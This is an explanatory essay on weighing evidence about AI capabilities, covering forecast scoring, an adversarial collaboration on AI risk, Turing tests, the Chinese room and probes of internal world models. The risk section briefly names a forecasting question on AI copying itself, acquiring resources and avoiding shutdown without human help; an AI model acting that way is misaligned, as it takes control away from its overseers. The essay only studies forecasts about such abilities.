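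The Bayesian and Mayo also disagree about how to handle the possible leak. A Bayesian can guess its probability and report 70% today. Mayo would want Ada and Ben to run a separate test for the leak before they claim evidence for anything. Ben may need a number today if he has to decide whether to buy the model, but he shouldn't treat it as a substitute for checking whether there was a leak.

The third disagreement is about whether the plan for when to stop testing matters. Suppose Ada planned to keep adding questions until the score looked good, and this happened after 20 questions. For a Bayesian, the ratio is still 175, because her plan didn't affect how probable each answer was. Mayo would count the plan against the result, because a tester who can choose when to stop has more chances to get a good score by luck. If the model's true success rate is 50%, the chance that the ratio reaches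 175 is at most 1 in 175, however many questions Ada adds. But if she keeps adding questions until a conventional significance test rejects a rate of 50%, she will eventually get a rejection even when the rate is exactly 50%. Ada should report her plan so that readers who use either method can interpret the score.

### Scoring the people who make forecasts

Bayes' rule is a way to revise probabilities, but it doesn't measure how good those probabilities were. Scoring rules do this by comparing a series of forecasts with what happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes each forecast by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Lower scores are better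 under both rules.

Suppose Ada gives AI a 90% chance of doing each of five tasks by December, and Ben gives it a 70% chance. AI does four of them.

| | Ada (90% each) | Ben (70% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty for each success | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Brier penalty for the failure | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| **Average Brier score** | **0.17** | **0.17** |
| Logarithmic penalty for each success | 0.105 | 0.357 |
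| Logarithmic penalty for the failure | 2.303 | 1.204 |
| **Average logarithmic score** | **0.545** | **0.526** |

Ada and Ben tie on the Brier score, but Ben does slightly better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If Ada had been 100% sure that AI would succeed at the task it failed, her Brier penalty for that task would have been 1 and her logarithmic penalty infinite.

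Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If Ben believes that a task has a 70% chance of success, he can expect a Brier penalty of 0.21 if he says 70%, 0.25 if he says 90% and 0.30 if he says 100%. A rule that used the plain difference instead of its square would encourage him to exaggerate, because his expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

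The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic penalties is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Ben's forecasts gave these five results a joint probability of 0.072 and Ada's gave them 0.066, a ratio of about 1.1. Five results are therefore very weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Even if every event had a 70% chance, a forecaster who said 70% would need roughly 340 independent questions to lead one who said 60% by twice the standard error of the Brier difference.

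### A writer who changed his estimates

Few people publish their probabilities both before and after a surprising result, but the LessWrong writer eggsyntax did in 2024. In June, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* asked whether language models can reason step by step in unfamiliar situations. The answer affects timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) because if models can't do this, developers will need at least one more breakthrough.

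The post gave three main reasons for doubt. Models did badly at the Blocksworld block-stacking problems, and almost completely failed them when the wording was disguised. They also did badly at planning trips and meetings, and at the ARC visual puzzles. A commenter soon found that the study of trips and meetings was full of errors, and eggsyntax added a warning. The post also said that if GPT-5 was much better at this sort of reasoning, that would suggest GPT-4 had been close to managing it, while little or no improvement would strengthen the sceptics' arguments.

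The evidence arrived sooner, with OpenAI's o1-preview. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), which eggsyntax published about four months after the first post, reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, up from 57.6% for the best earlier model. On disguised problems, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while the best earlier results were 0.8% without a worked example and 4.3% with one. The researchers who ran the test were well-known sceptics, so they had no obvious motive to overstate the model's performance. On the ARC puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, against 9% for GPT-4o.

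The table gives four of the revised forecasts. The last column is the likelihood ratio that would produce each change.

| Forecast | June 2024 | After o1-preview | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% | 2.3 |
| The GPT-5 generation reaches 85% on ARC with tools | 60% | 75% | 2 |
| The GPT-6 generation does so | 75% | 90% | 3 |
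| The current architecture, with tools, becomes able to do original AI research | 65% | 80% | 2.2 |

Though eggsyntax called for a "significant" update, these changes are modest, comparable to what one or two of the model's correct answers did to Ben's odds. They may also reflect other things that eggsyntax learned in those months. Modest changes are reasonable here, because a system could pass the disguised Blocksworld test and still be unable to do original research. The result bears much more directly on the belief that models can't reason about unfamiliar problems at all. Anyone who held that belief should have expected a score near zero, so 52.8% should have greatly weakened it. In a reply to a commenter, eggsyntax claimed only that o1-preview had overturned the best evidence for it.

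eggsyntax raised a fifth forecast, that models would keep improving at Blocksworld and ARC "as they scale", from 75% to 100% on the grounds that it had now happened. That increase was too large, because o1-preview used much more computing power while answering than earlier models did, as eggsyntax acknowledged elsewhere in the post. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that larger models would have done as well without the extra computing power, though this matters little for whether such systems can reason at all.

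The remaining gap between 97.8% and 52.8% is also hard to interpret because, according to the first post, some of the disguised problems conflicted with normal English usage and would be nearly incomprehensible to people.

The forecast about "original AI research" mattered most but was also the vaguest. The first post acknowledged that nobody could really define the term precisely enough to test it, and its author would not have bet on either side at 65%. eggsyntax later called the definition of general reasoning in both posts "fairly handwavy" in *eggsyntax's Shortform*. The ARC forecasts were easier to check because they specified a score, and the post suggested a limit of 10,000 model calls per problem for systems that use tools.

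### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

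Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views.

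The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments quite accurately.

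Some scholars do change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. But the scholars were judging their own open-mindedness, and many of the changes were small refinements.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 questions that might divide the groups. They also considered ideas from *Conditional Trees*, a companion project in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. The organisers then chose the most promising questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. For each one, the participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would consider the risk after a "yes". The organisers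 used the conservation of expected evidence to calculate how high each person would consider the risk after a "no".

The best question for bringing the groups' risk estimates closer together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. One participant, a sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and another, whom they call Yael, put it at 22.9%. Blake gave a "yes" a 15% chance, and Yael gave it 31.5%. After a "yes", Blake's estimate of the risk would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, which would put them further apart. After a "no", Blake's would stay at about 0.2% and Yael's would fall to 19.4%.

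Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two sides' chances of a "yes" into one of about 22%, then used it to weight the gaps expected after a "yes" and after a "no". On average, the gap shrinks from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7, or by roughly 5%. They report 5.35% because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned side becoming less worried if the event doesn't happen.

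The sceptics expect their estimates to move only a little, but this doesn't prove that they are closed-minded. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. If the chance were 20%, their estimate would already have to be at least 0.2% (20% × 1%). Sceptics can still react strongly to a surprise, as the median answers show.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
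|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
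| The American economy grows by 4% a year or more on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

These figures are rough because each group had only 11 members, who spent about ten minutes on most of the questions. Each entry is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person. But the last two rows suggest that a result can be strong evidence about what AI can do, or about its economic effects, and still hardly change anyone's mind about catastrophe.

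Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. That is reasonable if they trust those people to notice new evidence, but somebody still has to say what would persuade the researchers or the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because if there were one, they would already disagree less, though an example in the full report shows an exception. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so waiting until 2030 would remove almost all of their disagreement. Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants drew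 very different conclusions even when they imagined the same event.

The question about METR will also test the two groups as forecasters. The sceptics gave "no" a probability of 99% and the concerned group gave it 75%, so a "no" would favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A "yes" would favour the concerned group by a ratio of 25.

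## Claims about understanding, which behaviour alone may not settle

Ben now accepts that the model can solve about 90% of unfamiliar school problems. He still says that it doesn't understand arithmetic, and Ada says that it does. If they agree on how the model would answer every question, asking it more questions won't settle which of them is right.

"It understands" can support more predictions than "it answers well", because it implies that success on one kind of question will extend to related kinds. Suppose a pupil recites the definition of compound interest. A teacher who thinks the pupil understands it, and hasn't only memorised it, will also expect her to work out the interest on an unfamiliar loan, find the mistake in a misleading advertisement, and explain why the time savings take to double doesn't depend on the sum deposited. Ada can make the same kind of prediction about a model,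 and Ben can check it. But some philosophers have described systems that would pass every such test and, in their view, understand nothing.

### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the judge. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

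Turing accepted that a machine could think and still lose the imitation game, because its thinking might be so unlike a person's that a judge would spot it at once. He also expected a good player to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. In his sample conversation, the answer to 34,957 + 70,764 comes after a pause of about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100.

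The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, nobody could know that another person thinks except by being that person. He pointed out that oral examiners already use a version of his game to find out whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the poet answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

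Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that people judge each other on much more than conversation. They know that other people have similar nervous systems, grew up in similar ways and share an evolutionary history. This is a good reason to draw a stronger conclusion from a person's answers than from the same answers from a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's answers aren't evidence.

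### The Turing test in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran Turing's game with current systems. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen tested two groups, students at their university and people recruited online, and registered their plans in advance. They prompted some of the models to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

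| System | Judges who chose it as the human | Judges who identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% | 79% |

GPT-4.5 and Llama met Turing's forecast even without a persona, about 25 years later than he predicted. The result refutes the prediction that no machine could pass for a person in a short chat. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could also pass in a separate replication with 15-minute conversations.

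GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is weak evidence of understanding. Judges would choose a perfect imitation of a person half the time, but they chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it matched their idea of a human better than the real humans did. GPT-4o can write programs and translate between languages, but it did no better than ELIZA, which looks for keywords and fills in stock replies. A test that ranks those two together can't be a good measure of general ability. Prompting GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona also doubled its score without teaching it any new subject. Benjamin Bergen, who co-wrote the study, says in his university's account that the models won partly by making human mistakes and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

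Turing's oral examination is a better test of understanding than his imitation game, because the examiner can ask for reasons and follow them up. The examiner also doesn't need to judge whether the candidate sounds human.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that even perfect answers wouldn't be enough to show understanding. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when he receives certain others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". Eventually nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

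Searle concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room. If he is right, running a program is never enough for understanding. He still accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he allows that something else with the same causal powers as a brain could understand.

Many people answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, with its rule book and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol refers to a hamburger. This reply works only if Searle himself would have to understand Chinese whenever something in his head did. His critics deny that, and he accuses them of assuming that good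 answers require understanding. The thought experiment shows how the two sides' assumptions differ, but it can't show whose are true.

Searle's argument also can't be used to predict that a model will fail, because he stipulates that the answers are perfect. Bender and Koller, by contrast, expected their octopus to be unable to help with the bear. Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, complains that it is unclear what mechanism would persuade Searle that a system understood. Scientists can't look for "the causal powers of the brain" until someone specifies which powers matter.

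### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so Block imagines a huge team listing every one in which the machine's half is sensible, perhaps by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.

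This refutes the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, but Block thinks it plainly isn't intelligent, so it must matter how a system produces its replies. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance in his games is really the grandmasters'. Block doesn't require a machine to work as a brain does, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. But he admits he can't say what kind of processing is rich enough for intelligence.

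*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. For example, a machine with an hour of stored conversation cannot reply in the second hour. Block answers that the team could write a longer list for any longer test. That is true in principle, but any particular machine would still run out of stored replies.

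No real language model can work like Block's machine, because a table of every 1,000-token prompt would be far too large. Konigsberg writes that a system that reasons and one that memorises can be indistinguishable by their outputs. This holds only if their outputs match on every possible input, and altered mathematics problems can distinguish real systems that reason from those that memorise.

### Passing without the concept

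A system without a complete table of answers or a grasp of the subject could still use many shortcuts that work most of the time. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives an example from BERT, an early language model. BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with an argument, such as one for letting people with criminal convictions vote. It did almost as well as people, but researchers then discovered that words such as "not" often indicated the right statement. When they rewrote the questions so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

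In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for a similar gap in newer models. They reason that a short exam can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A model that misunderstands the concept in a way no person would may still answer those questions correctly.

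Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly about 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to decide whether something was an example of it, produce an example, or edit one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

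Mancoridis and colleagues reported failure rates of 55% for classifying examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them. Guessing would classify half the examples correctly, so they doubled the classification error rate to give guessing a failure rate of 100%. The models therefore misclassified about 27% of the examples.

These results count against the claim that a model that can define a concept can reliably use it. They less clearly show a kind of misunderstanding unique to machines. Many people can define a sonnet but can't write one, and psychologists who can explain confirmation bias still suffer from it. The argument that the misunderstanding is unique to machines depends on people with correct definitions doing much better on the same tasks, which researchers can measure. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

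When a model writes a rhyme and then judges it to be wrong, the failure is harder to explain by comparison with people who lack practice. The model's ability to recognise a rhyme did not guide its choice of word. But people also write sentences that they would mark as wrong a minute later. Letting the model check its draft before it answers would show whether it can't connect recognising rhymes with writing them or just didn't.

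### The Othello network

Ada claimed at the start that a chatbot keeps track of the pieces on a chessboard, but she could test this only through its moves. Researchers can now also look inside the network for a representation of the board, and the best-known example uses the simpler game of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs.

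In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only lists of squares, such as "C5", without the rules, a picture of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. When given the beginning of a new game, it rated an illegal move as most likely only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

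To check whether the network had memorised Othello games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Still, only 0.02% of its moves were illegal. This rules out memorising whole games as the explanation, but the network might have learned a long list of correlations between moves without representing the board.

They then trained a probe, a small separate program, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes its input. Using activations from the seventh layer, the probe misclassified only 1.7% of the squares. A probe can sometimes learn to compute the answer itself, so they also trained one on a network with random weights. Its error rate was about 26%, which suggests that the original network's activations represented the board as a result of training.

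That first success needed a fairly flexible probe. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this distinction worked well. The earlier ones had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong description, much as a model may fail a test only because the tester used the wrong prompt.

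### What would have counted against an internal board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, for example black instead of white on E6. If the network used its internal board to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions largely matched those moves, with an average of about 0.1 errors, compared with about 2.7 when the activations were left unchanged. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach.

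Many illegal moves in games that began with C5 would have counted against an internal board. So would a probe that did no better on the trained network than on the random one. Even with an accurate probe, altering the activations might have left the predicted moves unchanged or changed them in ways unrelated to E6, which would also have counted against it. The riskiest prediction was that the moves would change to match the altered board, because a network that relied only on correlations between moves would not be expected to respond correctly to an impossible board.

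*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this reasoning into a definition. Let *w* be a game up to some point, α(*w*) the list of moves the network receives, *f*(α(*w*)) the network's activations, and φ(*w*) the position on the board. The network contains a model of the board if some simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, satisfies *g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*), at least approximately.

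They add that the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the board position directly from the list of moves. This condition matters because data can contain more than people expect. For example, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough geographic map, so finding a map inside a language model may show little about what the network learned. On their view, a lookup table that perfectly predicted every position in noughts and crosses wouldn't have a model of the game. Their definition gives scientists a way to investigate Block's distinction, although it defines a world model rather than understanding.

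Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board, so the earlier result isn't peculiar to one network. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a network with one layer, so an accurate probe doesn't by itself show that a network does anything complex. The Othello network also seems to rely partly on brittle rules of thumb, and the game, with a vocabulary of 60 moves, is much simpler than English.

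In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic used a similar method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. The model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers then identified activity that represented Texas and replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that, at least for that question, the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. If it had simply associated Dallas with Austin, the replacement should not have changed its answer to Sacramento.

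They also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Ben had suspected that the model relied on memory, and Ada that it used a general procedure, but this mechanism isn't quite what either had in mind. The model's answer also exposes a weakness in Turing's oral examination, because a model can give a sensible explanation of a method it didn't use.

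### Three views of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer report that in a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, so the results reflect an earlier debate. The statement is also almost impossible to refute, because it sets no limit on computing power and doesn't define "non-trivial". Researchers who expected the same progress could have answered differently because they meant different things by "understand".

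One group thinks understanding is a pattern of abilities. On this view, a system understands a concept if it can explain it, recognise it, use it in new cases and correct mistakes about it. Trott calls the simplest version the "duck test". He leans towards it but recommends many different tests, since a model may understand in some respects and not in others. People with this view can accept the Potemkin results as evidence against a particular model's understanding. They have difficulty saying how many abilities are enough and how good those abilities must be.

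Others say understanding requires a certain inner process. They accept probes and interventions as direct evidence of it, and treat good answers as a sign that it may be present. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that people understand by means of compact theories about causes, and that such theories may make it easier to learn from a few examples and to reason about unfamiliar situations. On this view, a model without the process should do badly at both. If a model does them well, a supporter has to look for the process inside it or accept that another process can produce the same abilities. Searle's version doesn't link the process to abilities, since the man in his Chinese room answers perfectly without understanding Chinese.

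A third group says that understanding needs something beyond both behaviour and computation: a body, a social role or consciousness.

| What understanding requires | Evidence that its supporters can accept | Prediction about abilities |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of abilities | Performance on many related tasks | Success at some uses of a concept goes with success at others |
| A certain inner process | Probes and interventions, with behaviour as indirect evidence | Failures on unfamiliar problems if the process is missing |
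| The causal powers of a brain | Evidence of those powers, once someone specifies them | None |
| A body | Senses, movement and a history of contact with the world | Failures at physical tasks, if supporters name them |
| A social role | Whether people hold the system to its word | None |
| Consciousness | No agreed observation | None, unless supporters say what consciousness is needed for |

The claim that understanding requires a body, like Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, can be read as a prediction or a definition. Trott points out that if it is a definition, any test of understanding that a model passes must be a bad test, even if teachers have used it on children for years.

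A view may be true and very important even if no prediction about capabilities follows from it. Whether a system is conscious, for instance, could affect how people ought to treat it. But if Ben says that the model doesn't understand arithmetic because it isn't conscious, Ada should ask which sums he expects it to get wrong. If he can't name any, he has no reason to expect it to do badly on its next arithmetic test.

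## Judging a claim by its strongest and its weakest arguments

Ben says that the model can't understand arithmetic because it isn't conscious, but he can't name a sum that it will get wrong. Ada has answered his argument, but she can't conclude that nobody has a good reason to doubt the model, because she hasn't answered the firm's accountant. The accountant has noticed that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, and a small mistake in a ledger carries over into every later total.

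### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Logic textbooks usually define a straw man as a distorted version of an opponent's argument, which a critic attacks because it is easier to refute than the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, added another form, the weak man, in which a critic can quote a real opponent accurately but misrepresent the debate as a whole by choosing a weak one. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, also describe the hollow man, an argument that the critic invents and attributes to unnamed people, often with the words "some say". A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that a critic can construct.

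| Form | Example aimed at sceptics about AI | Example aimed at believers in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | A sceptic says that models don't grasp meaning, and the critic replies that they are obviously useful | A believer says that AI may soon do most office work, and the critic replies that no machine can know everything |
| Weak man | The critic refutes someone who dismisses AI because a chatbot sent him to a closed shop, and stops there | The critic points to a company head's failed forecast and ignores the measured trends |
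| Hollow man | "Some people think AI has never done anything useful" | "Some people think nobody will have a job by Christmas" |
| Steelman | The critic turns "it's only autocomplete" into a prediction that accuracy will collapse on unfamiliar problems | The critic turns "AGI is near" into a forecast based on METR's time horizons |

A critic can use a bad argument without committing a fallacy. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on these tactics, points out that teachers invent silly arguments for exercises, and that a poor argument may need an answer because many people believe it. Using the bad argument to end the discussion, or to suggest that the other side isn't worth hearing, is a fallacy. The blog post *The weak man* notes that this tactic works best on people who don't know the better arguments.

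The two camps have misdescribed each other. In a 2026 open letter to Scott Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker criticised predictions of AI doom for treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through people to a machine with "perfect omniscience". Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs to claim only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), expects AI to do nearly everything better than people. He too denies that it will be omniscient, though he thinks it may look that way to an unaided human. Neither writer, then, predicts the omniscience that Pinker criticises.

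Alexander's summary of Pinker isn't quite fair either. He writes that Pinker seems to have found further improvement implausible at every stage, but in the 2023 remark that Alexander quotes, Pinker doubted only that AI would "improve exponentially", which is compatible with expecting steady improvement. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

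Hollow men are harder to correct, because nobody can ask an unnamed person what he meant. In the essay that offered his wager, DeBoer complained that commentators keep invoking "leftist skeptics" whom they never quote or name, and who are almost impossible to find. He was right to ask for names, but they weren't hard to find. In the same month, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quoted several, including the writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, DeBoer himself called the term "stochastic parrot" accurate. He also used a hollow man in the wager essay, where he attributed to "many people", without naming any, the view that jobs will vanish within five years but perfect virtual-reality fantasies may take longer.

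Mowshowitz doesn't name his targets either. He thinks most people have no idea what current AI can do, because they have used only ChatGPT for trivial things and remember its failures from years ago. He says some cite studies that used bad prompts and were "obsolete before they were published". This may well describe public opinion, though he offers no survey. It would be a weak man if he used it against all doubts about AI, but he accepts as reasonable the view that AI will advance a great deal while daily life goes on much as before.

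His complaint about old failures is fair when a critic uses them to judge a new model such as GPT-6, but they are still useful for judging a forecast. Alexander recalls Marcus noting in 2022 that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, so Alexander was right.

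### What a bad argument shows

Suppose a man believes that AI will never replace accountants because he read it in his horoscope. Ada can show that horoscopes are worthless, but this should not change her probability that AI will replace accountants. He would have read the same horoscope whether or not the belief was true, so the horoscope's likelihood ratio is 1.

A well-known slogan for this is "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". In a LessWrong post of that title, Zack_M_Davis explains that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random gets about half of them right, so reversing his answers does no better. To get every question wrong, he would need to know the answers as well as someone who got every question right.

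Weak arguments can count against a claim when they are all that capable advocates have found after a serious search. Suppose Ada is 50% sure that the model has a serious weakness in accounting, and ten experienced auditors spend a month looking for one. She thinks they have an 80% chance of finding a convincing example if the weakness exists, and a 10% chance of finding something that looks like one if it doesn't. The auditors report only trivial slips. The probability of that result is 20% if there is a weakness and 90% if there isn't, so her belief in the weakness should fall from 50% to about 18%.

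If the searchers were casual users with a free afternoon, the chances might be 10% and 5%, and their failure would lower Ada's belief only to about 49%. She also has to look at the auditors' strongest findings. Her friends' taste determines which sceptics they mock, so reading only those sceptics would teach her little about the model.

A strong-looking argument can also mislead. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* describes its writer reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and finding it so obviously correct that looking for rebuttals hardly seemed worth the trouble. Some advocates can argue persuasively for almost anything. If an advocate could have argued equally well for the opposite view, their eloquence is no evidence for the view they defended.

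### The best demonstration and the worst blunder

People choose examples the same way they choose arguments. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have verified the proof. DeBoer's example is a model that placed a pool hall for patients in the basement of a high-security psychiatric hospital, in a building that didn't exist. Neither example shows how a model usually performs.

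What readers can learn from an advocate's examples depends on how the advocate picked them. Suppose a model has attempted 100 tasks. Ada thinks it succeeds 90% of the time, and Ben thinks 50%. If they draw ten of the tasks at random and find that the model succeeded at all ten, the likelihood ratio is 1.8^10, or about 357, in Ada's favour. If the developer picks ten successes to show them, the ratio is about 1, because a model that succeeds half the time will also have at least ten successes in 100 attempts. A critic who picks three failures tells them just as little, since Ada and Ben both expect at least three failures in 100 attempts.

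Readers can still learn from what an advocate leaves out. If the developer searched all 100 tasks for successes, wanted to show as many as possible, and reported ten, there were probably no others. That would count heavily against Ben's estimate and even more heavily against Ada's.

A chosen example can still matter for a particular decision. The Riemann proof is relevant to a mathematician who can check the model's work, and the pool hall example is relevant to a hospital considering letting the model direct visitors. But neither example shows whether the model can do the other task.

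### For and against steelmanning

The main reason to steelman a view is that refuting a poor argument leaves the better ones unanswered. If Ada can answer the best case for doubting the model, she has much less to worry about from the others. Steelmanning also helps people who have a good point but put it badly. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a teacher who sharpens a student's clumsy objection to a philosopher so that the student can see how to improve it.

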